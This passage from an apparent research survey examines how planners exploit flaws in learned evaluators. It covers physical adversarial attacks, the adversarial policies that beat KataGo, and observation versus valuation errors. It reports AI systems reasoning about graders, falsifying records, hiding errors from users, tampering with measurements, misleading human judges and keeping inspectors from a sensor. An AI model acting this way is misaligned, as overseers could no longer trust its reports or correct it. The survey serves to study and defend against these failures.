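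The versions of o3 in these experiments had no safety training, and later training changed the results unevenly. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 55% of answers to 3% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95% to under 1%. In a test with an impossible programming task, such reasoning fell only from 62% to 58%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large drop means the model stopped thinking about the scorer or only stopped writing about it.

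## What the physical world lets a planner reach

An attacker on an image classifier can set every pixel to any value. A planner can only reach states through its actions, so it may be unable to produce many of the states that would fool its evaluator. A warehouse robot, for example, can't rearrange the shelves into an arbitrary pattern of colours. This limit barely restricts a language model, which can write any string of tokens.

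A planner's reachable set contains the states it can bring about with the actions, time and resources it has. Given a minute, a robot arm can reach most arrangements of three blocks on a table, but it can't turn the blocks into gold. The value function's errors on states outside the reachable set can't lead the planner to a bad outcome, however large they are.

### When a reachable error does harm

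A reachable error is harmless if it is too small to change the planner's choice. If the evaluator scores the best good plan correctly, the planner will choose a bad state only if the evaluator overrates that state by more than the difference in true value between the two. Suppose the best good plan is worth 0.5, and every reachable bad state is worth 0 but overrated by up to 0.3. The planner chooses the good plan, even if there are thousands of such errors. If a new tool then lets the planner reach a state that is worth 0 but overrated by 0.9, it chooses that state, even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

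The tool might also make a better plan possible. If that plan is worth 1.0 and the evaluator scores it correctly, the planner chooses it and the error of 0.9 does no harm. Widening the reachable set can raise the highest score among good plans as well as bad ones, so the outcome depends on which rises more.

Suppose each bad state has a one-in-a-million chance of being overrated by enough to beat the best good plan, independently of the others. A planner that can reach 1,000 bad states has about a 0.1% chance that at least one of them would win. With a million, the chance is 63%. More options alone can therefore take a planner from almost certainly safe to probably unsafe, if the best good plan stays the same.

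### Imagined states and executed states

While it searches, a planner scores the states that its world model predicts, without acting in the real world. Physics therefore limits the search only as far as the world model has learned physics.

Suppose a delivery robot's world model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a glass door. The search may well choose the route through the door because it is the shortest. The robot can't get through as predicted, but it has already rejected a route that works, and it hits the glass. The evaluator never scored the broken door because the world model didn't predict it. Similarly, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller found a trick for putting out fireballs that worked only in the learned imitation of the game.

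Physical limits don't prevent an exploit when the world model is right and the evaluator is wrong. If the evaluator scores imitation diamonds as highly as real ones, a planner can have a factory make imitations and get the result it predicted. A better world model therefore removes only the exploits that are physically impossible.

Executing a plan also produces feedback. Tian and colleagues' robots often recovered from a bad plan by observing the result and planning again, though how often varied by task. This helps only if whatever checks the result detects the error, and if the first mistake can still be corrected.

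### Adversarial objects

Researchers first tested whether adversarial examples survive physical conditions by printing them. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photos to an image classifier. They did nothing to help the attacks survive this process. They counted how many of the images that had fooled the classifier digitally no longer did.

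They compared the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, with two methods that take many small steps. One only lowers the score of the correct class, and the other raises the score of the class the classifier rated least likely. Every method could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels.

| Attack | Share undone by printing and photographing, random images | Share undone, images chosen because the digital attack gave a confident wrong answer |
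|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Many steps, away from the correct class | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The more refined attacks were more fragile when printed and photographed. The many-step attacks were even more fragile on the images where they had worked best digitally. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that these methods reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. If planners behave similarly, a search that ignores physical noise will often find exploits that the noise destroys.

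An attacker can include the noise in the search, however. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, chose a set of conditions, such as viewing angles, lighting and printing errors, and maximized the average success over random draws from it:

maximize (average over t of log P(target class | t(x′))) − λ · (average over t of the distance between t(x′) and t(x))

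Here t is one random set of conditions, and t(x′) is what the camera would see under them. The method produced a 3D-printed turtle that a standard classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from many angles and a turtle in 2. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and a baseball in 10.

An attack that must work under more conditions needs larger changes, but it can still succeed. By Athalye and colleagues' measure of visible difference, the changes to simulated 3D objects were about 100 times as large as those to flat images, and they reached the target class in 83% of views, compared with 96% for flat images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) found the same pattern with changes too small to see. Purely digital attacks failed once printed, but attacks optimized using photographs of the printouts often reduced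 the classifier's accuracy to zero.

A planner with a good world model already searches in the second way. It scores predicted outcomes, so if the model predicts blur, friction and changing light, the search discards plans that these would spoil. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, had no model of the printer or the camera.

### Road signs and robot arms

Road signs became the standard test of whether such objects would matter outside a laboratory. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, listed the limits on an attacker. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, the attacker can't alter the background, the camera may miss faint changes, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Within these limits, they put a few black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a stop sign. A classifier misread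 the stop sign as their chosen sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

Eykholt and colleagues had built that classifier themselves, and critics soon questioned whether the result would hold for other systems. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group found that the same signs didn't fool the best object detectors, which have to locate a sign as well as identify it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

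The broadest test so far was much less favourable to attackers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used published attacks to try to hide signs from four car models on sale in the United States. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two successes show that some commercial systems are vulnerable, but the attacks didn't generalize. The researchers had first reproduced the attacks on the original kinds of model with similar or better results, so poor replication doesn't explain the low rate.

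One reason may be that the system keeps each sign it detects until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every look. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each of 20 looks, the sign stays hidden throughout only 12% of the time. Keeping detections helps an attack that makes the system detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. With a 10% chance at each of the 20 looks, that attack succeeds 88% of the time. Real looks at the same sign aren't independent, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on that. The attackers also had no access to the cars' models, which probably explains part of the gap.

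The same asymmetry should apply to plans. If an evaluator scores only the final state, a bad plan can succeed by reaching one overrated state. If every stage has to score well, the evaluator must overrate the plan throughout, or the plan must have very few stages. The empty sentence succeeded against Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen reward model by having very few stages.

Attacks on robots have been more successful recently. They usually target models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch 18 centimetres wide reduced a real robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that printed patches made a real robot fail in every run,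 though the paper shows only a few runs. It also notes that smooth movement and mechanical slack can partly offset wrong decisions.

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something in particular. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested a patch meant to make a robot arm pick up a watch when it had been told to pick up a toy bee. The attackers optimized the patch on states the robot reached while the patch was affecting it, and the attack worked in 8 of 15 trials. A simpler attack worked in 4 of 15, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

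Some of the damage a patch does comes from putting anything unusual in view. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, placed a patch under objects in simulated tasks, with realistic perspective and objects hiding parts of it. Their best patch cut average success from 95.5% to 32.5%, but a random patch cut it to 62.25%, so more than half of the drop required no search. On a second robot model, which they had not used to design the patches, a random patch reduced success only from 99% to 92.25%, while one of the optimized patches reduced it to 41.75%.

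In all of these tests, people made the object and placed it in front of the system being attacked. The results show that physical objects can cause errors in trained models, but not that a robot would make such an object in the course of its own work. The next section covers a further problem, that of an agent that alters what its own sensors detect.

### Opponents limited to legal moves

Games are a closer comparison with planning, because the attacker can influence the victim only through its actions. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained attackers against fixed victims in contests between simulated robots, including a game in which a runner has to get past a blocker. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps against copies of their opponents, while the attackers trained for only 20 million.

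The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner lost to it 86% of the time, compared with 47% against a normal blocker. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against this adversary. The blocker had therefore been winning by changing what the runner observed rather than by physically obstructing it. A blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of the time, so unusual behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

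Tighter rules weakened the attack. In a sumo game, where a player who falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents did. The attack was also weaker between four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for an adversary to control. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so this comparison doesn't show how much having fewer joints mattered.

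Gleave discussed these limits in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. In the simulator, limbs can't pass through each other, joints bend only so far, and a goalkeeper that leaves the goal area loses. Gleave expected the attack to work on other networks trained by self-play, but to become much harder against programs that search ahead, because their search would reveal the consequences of a bad move.

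*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo is a planner that chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They trained the adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

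| KataGo's search per move, in visits to the tree | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already far stronger than any human. Running 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Gleave was right that search makes the attack harder, but search doesn't make the program safe.

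The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value network typically gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. Because the network misjudges many positions in a row, tree search can't correct the mistake if it stops short of the capture, as in the factory example. An expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help.

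Go limits a player to at most 361 placements a turn, but over a whole game these combine into roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a tight limit on each action can still leave a huge number of reachable states. KataGo's weakness to adversarial play has also survived attempts to remove it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new adversary won 56% of its games against a KataGo network from May 2024, at 65,536 visits a move, although that network had trained on earlier versions of the attack.

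Banning senseless play doesn't remove the problem either. In a coin-collecting game studied in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an adversary can reduce the reward to zero simply by collecting nothing. Even when required to play rationally, it exploited its partner's assumption that both players would move around each other clockwise. The partner earned a reward of 4.6 with this adversary, compared with 240 when it played with a copy of itself.

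These results support both sides of the dispute. KataGo chose moves that its value network overrated, and its search was not designed to find errors. But an opponent had to lead it to positions where those moves were available. Nobody is known to have exploited the ring before, despite years of self-play and heavy public use. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find and remove the easy exploits, leaving those that rarely come up in ordinary play. Without an opponent, a planner would have to reach such states by itself.

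Access to its evaluator's scores would give a planner one advantage over an outside attacker. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) trained attackers in a simulated football game. Those that could read the victim's internal activity did as well after 5 million time steps as ordinary attackers did after 50 million. Attackers that saw only the victim's value estimate and likely actions fell in between. A planner that only compares scores is closest to this middle group, while one that follows the evaluator's gradient uses more of its internal workings. The comparison is loose, because these attackers were trying to defeat another player.

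### Valid designs that fool their predictor

In computer-aided design, a program searches for a molecule or protein that a trained model predicts will work, for example by binding to a disease-related protein. Software can restrict the search to valid structures, which obey the rules of chemistry and which a laboratory could at least try to make, but a valid molecule can still be useless.

Suppose one valid molecule in 10,000 works, and the model gives a high score to all of those but also to one useless molecule in 1,000. A search through a million valid molecules then finds about 100 that work and 1,000 that don't, so only about 9% of its candidates work, even though all of them are physically possible.

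Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, looked for a stronger effect, in which the search exploits the quirks of the particular predictor guiding it. They split the data on known molecules in half and trained the guiding predictor on one half. They also trained two control predictors for the same property, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. As the search went on, the guiding predictor's scores rose further than the controls' did, so some of the gain came from features that only the guiding predictor rewarded.

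No laboratory made these molecules, so the controls stand in for real measurements and may themselves be wrong. If the predictors already disagree about ordinary molecules, some of the gap would appear even with little search. The experiment is better evidence that scores become inflated than that the molecules are bad.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem more generally in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They study how to design things such as proteins, superconducting materials and robot bodies from a fixed set of past experiments. They argue that a search against an ordinary learned model easily finds designs that the model scores too highly, and they train their own model to give lower scores to the designs that such a search finds.

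Molecular design differs from the Go games because chemists normally make and test a candidate before anyone relies on it. If they test 50 of the 1,100 candidates above, they should find four or five that work, and the failures will use up some time and materials. The same predictor would be dangerous in a system that used its highest-scoring molecule without testing it first.

### Whether more reach also brings more correction

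A more capable agent can reach more states. An agent that can hire people, order equipment and run a factory can make imitation diamonds, which an agent that can only move blocks can't do. People who see planners as attackers therefore take little comfort from the physical limits of present systems. Those limits may disappear as an agent acquires tools, and the evaluator may have no training data on the states that the tools make possible.

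Critics can answer that a planner acting in the world, unlike an attacker editing an image, has to take many steps, and that each one produces evidence. A factory that switches to imitation diamonds has to buy different materials, install machines and ship the first crate, and somebody may notice at any stage. If a plan has 50 stages and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing the mistake, the mistake has about an 8% chance of going unnoticed to the end.

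This argument depends heavily on the checks being independent. A checker with the same blind spot as the evaluator will probably miss the mistake at every stage. In the games KataGo lost, the whole board was visible and KataGo re-evaluated it before each of its moves, yet its estimate often changed only when the loss was one move away. Checking fifty times with the same faulty evaluator may be little better than checking once. A customer who tests the stones is a much better check, because the test doesn't depend on the evaluator.

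A more capable agent can also leave less evidence. As in the example of the slow judges, an agent with a good world model can carry out an exploit without first making failed attempts that would have warned people. It may also need fewer stages, or finish them all before anyone has examined the first.

Developers can get more evidence if they widen an agent's reach gradually. In the earlier illustration, where one bad state in a million would win, each extra 1,000 bad states add about a 0.1% chance of a harmful choice. Adding a million at once carries a 63% chance, and adding them 1,000 at a time carries the same total risk if nobody learns anything between steps. Going gradually is safer only if people can judge the new outcomes after each step, correct the evaluator before the next one, and undo the first bad outcome.

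## Fooled observations and bad world states

A planner that carries out an overrated plan changes the world, whereas an invisible change to a photograph that makes a classifier label a panda a gibbon affects only the label. People can correct the planner's evaluator only if they judge the plan's result properly. The evaluator can misjudge a result because it receives misleading information about what happened (an observation error) or because it gives the wrong score despite accurate information (a valuation error).

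### A diamond, a camera and some concrete

Suppose an agent has to protect a diamond in a vault from one expected burglary. The diamond is worth 10 to its owner if it is undamaged and she can take it out, and 0 otherwise. A learned evaluator scores the vault from a camera picture. The agent considers four plans:

| | Valuation right | Valuation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Observation faithful** | Fit a lock that stops four burglars in five. Score 8, true value 8 | Fill the vault with concrete in full view of the camera. Score 10, true value 0 |
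| **Observation misleading** | Tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leave the vault open. Score 10, true value 0 | Fill the vault with concrete, which cracks the diamond where the camera can't show it. Score 10, true value 0 |

The evaluator gives the concrete full marks because nobody can steal the diamond, and ignores the fact that the owner can't get it out either. If it knew about the crack, it would lower the score of the last plan to 4, which is still too high. In general,

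score − true value = (score − score with accurate information) + (score with accurate information − true value)

The first bracket is the observation error and the second is the valuation error. For the cracked diamond they are 6 and 4.

A planner that maximizes the score will reject the lock. If the owner installs perfect sensors, the photograph's score falls to 0, but the intact diamond in concrete still gets 10. If she instead corrects the valuation but keeps the old camera, both concrete plans fall to 0, but the photograph still gets 10. The planner will choose the lock only after she makes both repairs.

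The photograph plan's score also depends on what the evaluator is given to score during planning. If it scores the picture the camera will produce, an accurate world model predicts a picture of a diamond, and the plan gets 10. If it scores the predicted contents of the vault, the plan gets 0, for the same reason that the diamond-making agent described earlier chose not to rewrite its value network. Developers may not know which kind of evaluator they have trained. As long as nobody tampers with the camera, the picture matches the vault's contents, so the training data fit both kinds.

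### The robot hand

The best-known observation error comes from early work on learning from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips, and trained an agent on the model's scores while people kept comparing the agent's latest behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

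More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the people making them were fooled. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI did not report how often the trick occurred, so the case shows that training can produce such a trick, but not how likely it is to do so.

### Users who see only part of what happened

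Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an agent installs software and the user sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log then contains no message about the installation, the user can't tell whether it failed or the agent never attempted it.

Some made-up values show why training might favour suppression. A successful installation is worth 10, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worse, at −6, because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success always appears in the log. A user who finds no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent didn't try, so she values a blank log at −0.6.

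- An agent that shows its errors gets an average rating of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, which is also its true value.
- An agent that hides them gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 4.7, but its true value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.

Training on this user's feedback teaches the agent to hide errors. If she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two-thirds, a blank log would look worse to her than an error message, and the agent would no longer benefit from hiding errors. Lang and colleagues found a similar threshold in their example, and simulated agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

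Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a sceptical user assumes that the agent has done nothing unless a log shows otherwise, so the agent produces a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that these two problems cover all the cases. For any policy,

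average rating − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If training prefers a policy that is truly worse than the best one, that policy must have a higher rating and a lower true value. Its rating minus its true value is therefore larger than the best policy's, so the user must overestimate the agent more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation deceptive inflation and reduced underestimation overjustification. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a fixed observation for each state, but not that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

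The user's ignorance of the agent's habits matters too. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaved would rate it correctly on average, even if she saw very little. In the example above, she would know that a blank log always meant a hidden failure.

Developers might instead tell the training algorithm what the user can see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary training had failed, and it produced the best policy in three of them, once by luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looked the same to the user whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so her feedback couldn't show that she valued the two cases differently.

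### Several sensors instead of one

The owner of the diamond could add more sensors, but an agent may be able to fool all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a language model can learn to recognize when the sensors have been fooled.

Each example in one collection is a short computer program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the shine and description checks so that they always pass, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness. All three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone.

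The training set has 5,000 simple programs without successful tampering and 20,000 harder ones. All the measurements are positive in half of the harder programs, and the diamond is missing in a fifth of those, but the detector gets no labels showing which ones.

One detection method looks for programs in which the measurements disagree. If the vault passes the hardness check but fails the shine check, something has probably interfered with one of them. The method learns what such programs have in common and looks for the same signs where all the measurements are positive. It beat simple baselines on the vault programs, on stories about an AI that might fake its profits, and on a contrived text-editing task. It did not beat them on the fourth collection, where the task was to find faulty programs that happen to pass all their tests.

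It is unclear how well the methods work on the vault programs, because the paper contradicts itself. According to one passage, they performed nowhere near as well as a detector trained on the correct answers, but according to another, four of them came close.

The benchmark also contains no agent that tampers to raise its score. Roger and colleagues created the tampering themselves, using hand-written code templates and stories by GPT-4, so their results are evidence about whether developers could catch tampering, not whether planners will attempt it. The method based on disagreement needs examples of partly failed tampering, and a capable agent might leave few. None of the methods would flag the uncracked diamond in concrete, since every reading there is accurate.

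### Wrong answers that convince people

An observation error can also occur when people have all the evidence but no time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

In one task, a language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 15 minutes of reading, and human judges had three minutes to evaluate the answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which judges had ten minutes to test. The model earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly try a few simple cases.

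| Task and reward | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after training | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

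The answers hardly became more accurate. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first test a judge wrote, although its pass rate on the dataset's own tests was higher (58.3%, compared with 26.8% for the trained model).

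In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the question task. The program cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the language model. GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story. In reruns of the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

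Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference, though the newer model or the added reasoning must explain some of it.

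This failed replication covers only one of the three settings and doesn't repeat the study with human judges. About a third of the programming problems were also too long for the space allowed, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that task. They doubt that the original experiment shows how often training on human feedback rewards misleading people in a normal setup, though they don't dispute that it can.

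The original result still shows what happens when a model can't find the right answer. Without the story, the language model could raise its score only by arguing better, just as Tiwari and colleagues' small model could do little on AIME problems except make its answers look better. A reward model without the story is an extreme case of the user described by Lang and colleagues, who sees only a log. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic. Chatbot users often rate answers without seeing the web pages behind them, but a developer would rarely withhold the question's source from the model that has to answer it.

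*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements. These results don't separate the two kinds of error. A reader who believes a false claim has made an observation error, but one who enjoys the rhetoric may understand the answer and still overvalue it.

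### Accurate pictures, wrong values

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. The height measurement was correct, so a more precise sensor would not have helped.

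People had written that reward by hand, so no trained model made a mistake. Christiano and colleagues observed a similar failure with a learned reward in the game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what matters in the game. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The comparisons came from the game's real score, so no human evaluator was fooled. Comparisons collected throughout training would have included these rallies and could have corrected the reward model. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have corrected the robot hand's behavior.

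Developers can find out which error caused a bad score by rescoring the outcome after giving the evaluator full and accurate information about it. If the score becomes correct, the problem was the observation, but if it stays wrong, the problem is the valuation. The imitation diamonds reveal a valuation error if the evaluator still counts them as diamonds when given their exact composition. The agent doesn't have to tamper with anything to exploit such an error, as with the grader exploits that worry Turner.

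The test is harder to apply to a network that turns a picture directly into a score, because the network has no separate input for a description of the facts. The test also requires someone who knows what really happened.

### Which error does more harm

Fooling a sensor can be nearly harmless. The robot hand left the object where it was, and the researchers lost some training time. The harm is greater when people rely on the reading. For example, the vault's owner might have hired a guard if the camera had shown her an open door.

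An agent that plans further ahead may also have a reason to keep people away from the sensor. The agent with the vault scores 10 points a day with the photograph and 8 with the lock, so if it considers only one day, it prefers the photograph. Now suppose it plans for a year, and each day there is a 1% chance that an inspector finds the photograph, after which the score is 0. The photograph then lasts about 97 days on average and yields about 970 points, while the lock yields 8 × 365 = 2,920, so the agent prefers the lock. But if it can also keep inspectors out, the photograph yields 3,650 points and is again the better choice.

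Krakovna and colleagues discuss a more direct kind of interference, which they call reward tampering. Every reward exists somewhere in the world, as a number in a computer or a preference in someone's head, and an agent might change it. A traffic system, for example, could nudge drivers to choose destinations that are easier to reach. Reward tampering is neither of the two errors in the table, because the agent changes the standard itself.

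A valuation error is usually easier to notice. The camera shows the concrete on the first day, and the owner can object, but the diamond is already inside it, so the objection can only prevent the next mistake. A visible valuation error is probably the milder problem when the action can be reversed, but an irreversible action can do all its damage before anyone corrects the evaluator.

An observation error that the agent protects from correction is likely to be worse than either of these, because it also hides any valuation errors. However, this requires an agent that can predict and prevent inspections, and none of the experiments on observation errors above involved such an agent. A valuation error requires only that the planner can carry out the overrated plan.

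### What attacks on classifiers can tell us

Most research on adversarial examples concerns observation. The attacker alters a picture of a panda so that it still shows a panda, and the researchers count how often the classifier fails to recognize it. The stickers on stop signs and the 3D-printed turtle also change what a camera records without changing the correct label. These experiments hold the state of the world fixed, so they can't measure whether a model would value a new state correctly.

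They don't cover every observation error either. A classifier that reports a diamond from the photograph over the lens has correctly identified what is in the picture. The mistake is assuming that the picture shows the vault. Even if a developer made the classifier immune to every invisible pixel change, the photograph would work just as well.

We can learn more about valuation from experiments on reward models, such as those of Gao and colleagues. But a reward model scoring an essay has to work out what the essay claims as well as how good it is, so a high score for a bad essay could come from an error in either step.

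The arithmetic of small changes may also apply less well, because a search has less of an advantage over random noise when there are fewer inputs to adjust. If a linear evaluator receives ten accurate facts about the vault instead of 10,000 pixels, the advantage falls from a factor of 100 to about 3. But the evaluator can still make a large error if a planner pushes one of those facts far outside the range of the training data, as the planner in the bakery did with the additive.

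## Training evaluators against the exploits found

If a planner works like an attacker, adversarial training, the standard defence against attackers, should also protect evaluators. Adversarial training searches for inputs that a model gets wrong and trains the model on them with correct labels.

### The objective and the loop

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ (theta) that give a model f the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give it the lowest average loss under attack:

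minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with every δ smaller than ε

The inner maximum is the usual attack on a classifier. Each training step runs this attack on the current model, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the resulting loss.

If a linear model gives a weight w to the faint texture that averages +0.4 in cats and −0.4 in dogs, the texture adds 0.4w on average to the correct answer's score on ordinary pictures, so ordinary training increases w. An attacker who can shift the texture by 1 changes that contribution to −0.6w, so adversarial training reduces w to 0. The model then loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures, where the texture was helpful.

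This objective reuses the old label y after the change, which is valid only if the change is small. An exploit of a reward model can be a completely different text, so it needs a label of its own. For reward models the method becomes a loop:

1. Search for answers that the reward model overrates.
2. Label them.
3. Add them to the training data and retrain the reward model.
4. Attack the new model, and repeat until the attack fails.

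In the bakery example, one round of retraining would be enough. Someone bakes the planner's bread with 10 units of additive and finds that it is worth −100, not the predicted +5. If the score has the form −(x − 1)² + by, where y is the amount of additive, the new batch fits only if b is −10, so the planner stops using the additive. One label corrects the score for every amount because b is the only parameter the evaluator has for the additive. A more flexible evaluator might learn the correct score for 10 units and still score 9 units too high.

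### Two rounds of attack and retraining

Bukharin and colleagues trained their attacking policy to find exploits that they could then train the reward model against. They paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, labelled the ordinary answer as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data. Then they trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked that one. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

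A rule labeled the pairs, and nobody read them before training. The rule accepted an attack only if the target scored it above the average ordinary answer and the two reward models disagreed about it far more than usual. On the attacking policy's answers, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score, so strong disagreement usually meant a bad answer. The correlation was only −0.05 on ordinary answers, where disagreement is a poor guide to quality.

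Ordinary reinforcement learning could then run for about three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit the reward model, or two to three times as many in the experiments with real preference data. The best answers during training were only slightly better than before. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The main benefit was therefore that answer quality declined later, which gives developers more room for error in deciding when to stop training.

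The retrained models did as well as or better than two kinds of averaging over several reward models. They also made training more stable than a simpler method that adds answers to unrelated prompts as bad examples, although that method did well too. This is some evidence that searching for exploits helps more than adding random bad answers.

The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too alike and that the reward model overfitted to them.

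The attack's failure after two rounds is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because each round used the same attack, which looks for answers on which two reward models disagree. It misses answers that both models overrate, so these errors can remain when the loop ends.

### Adversarial training for a planner's world model

Agrawal and colleagues applied the min-max objective to the world models that robot planners use. Suppose z is the model's summary of the current state, a is an action and z′ is the summary of the state that actually followed. Their method, adversarial world modelling, trains the model f by

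minimize over θ: average of [ maximum over δ and η of ‖ f(z + δ, a + η) − z′ ‖² ]

where δ and η are small changes to the state and the action. One step of the fast gradient sign method finds these changes. Attacks with two or three steps took longer and gave about the same results.

The method needs no new labels because it keeps the recorded next state z′ as the target. That target is slightly wrong, since a different action would have led to a slightly different state. The error is negligible for small changes, but allowing large changes to the state sometimes made planning much worse.

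Agrawal and colleagues compared this with online world modelling, which is closer to the loop for reward models. They ran the planner, executed its plans in a simulator, and trained the world model on the resulting states, so the planner's own plans had perfect labels. The table shows the share of 50 problems that each combination solved.

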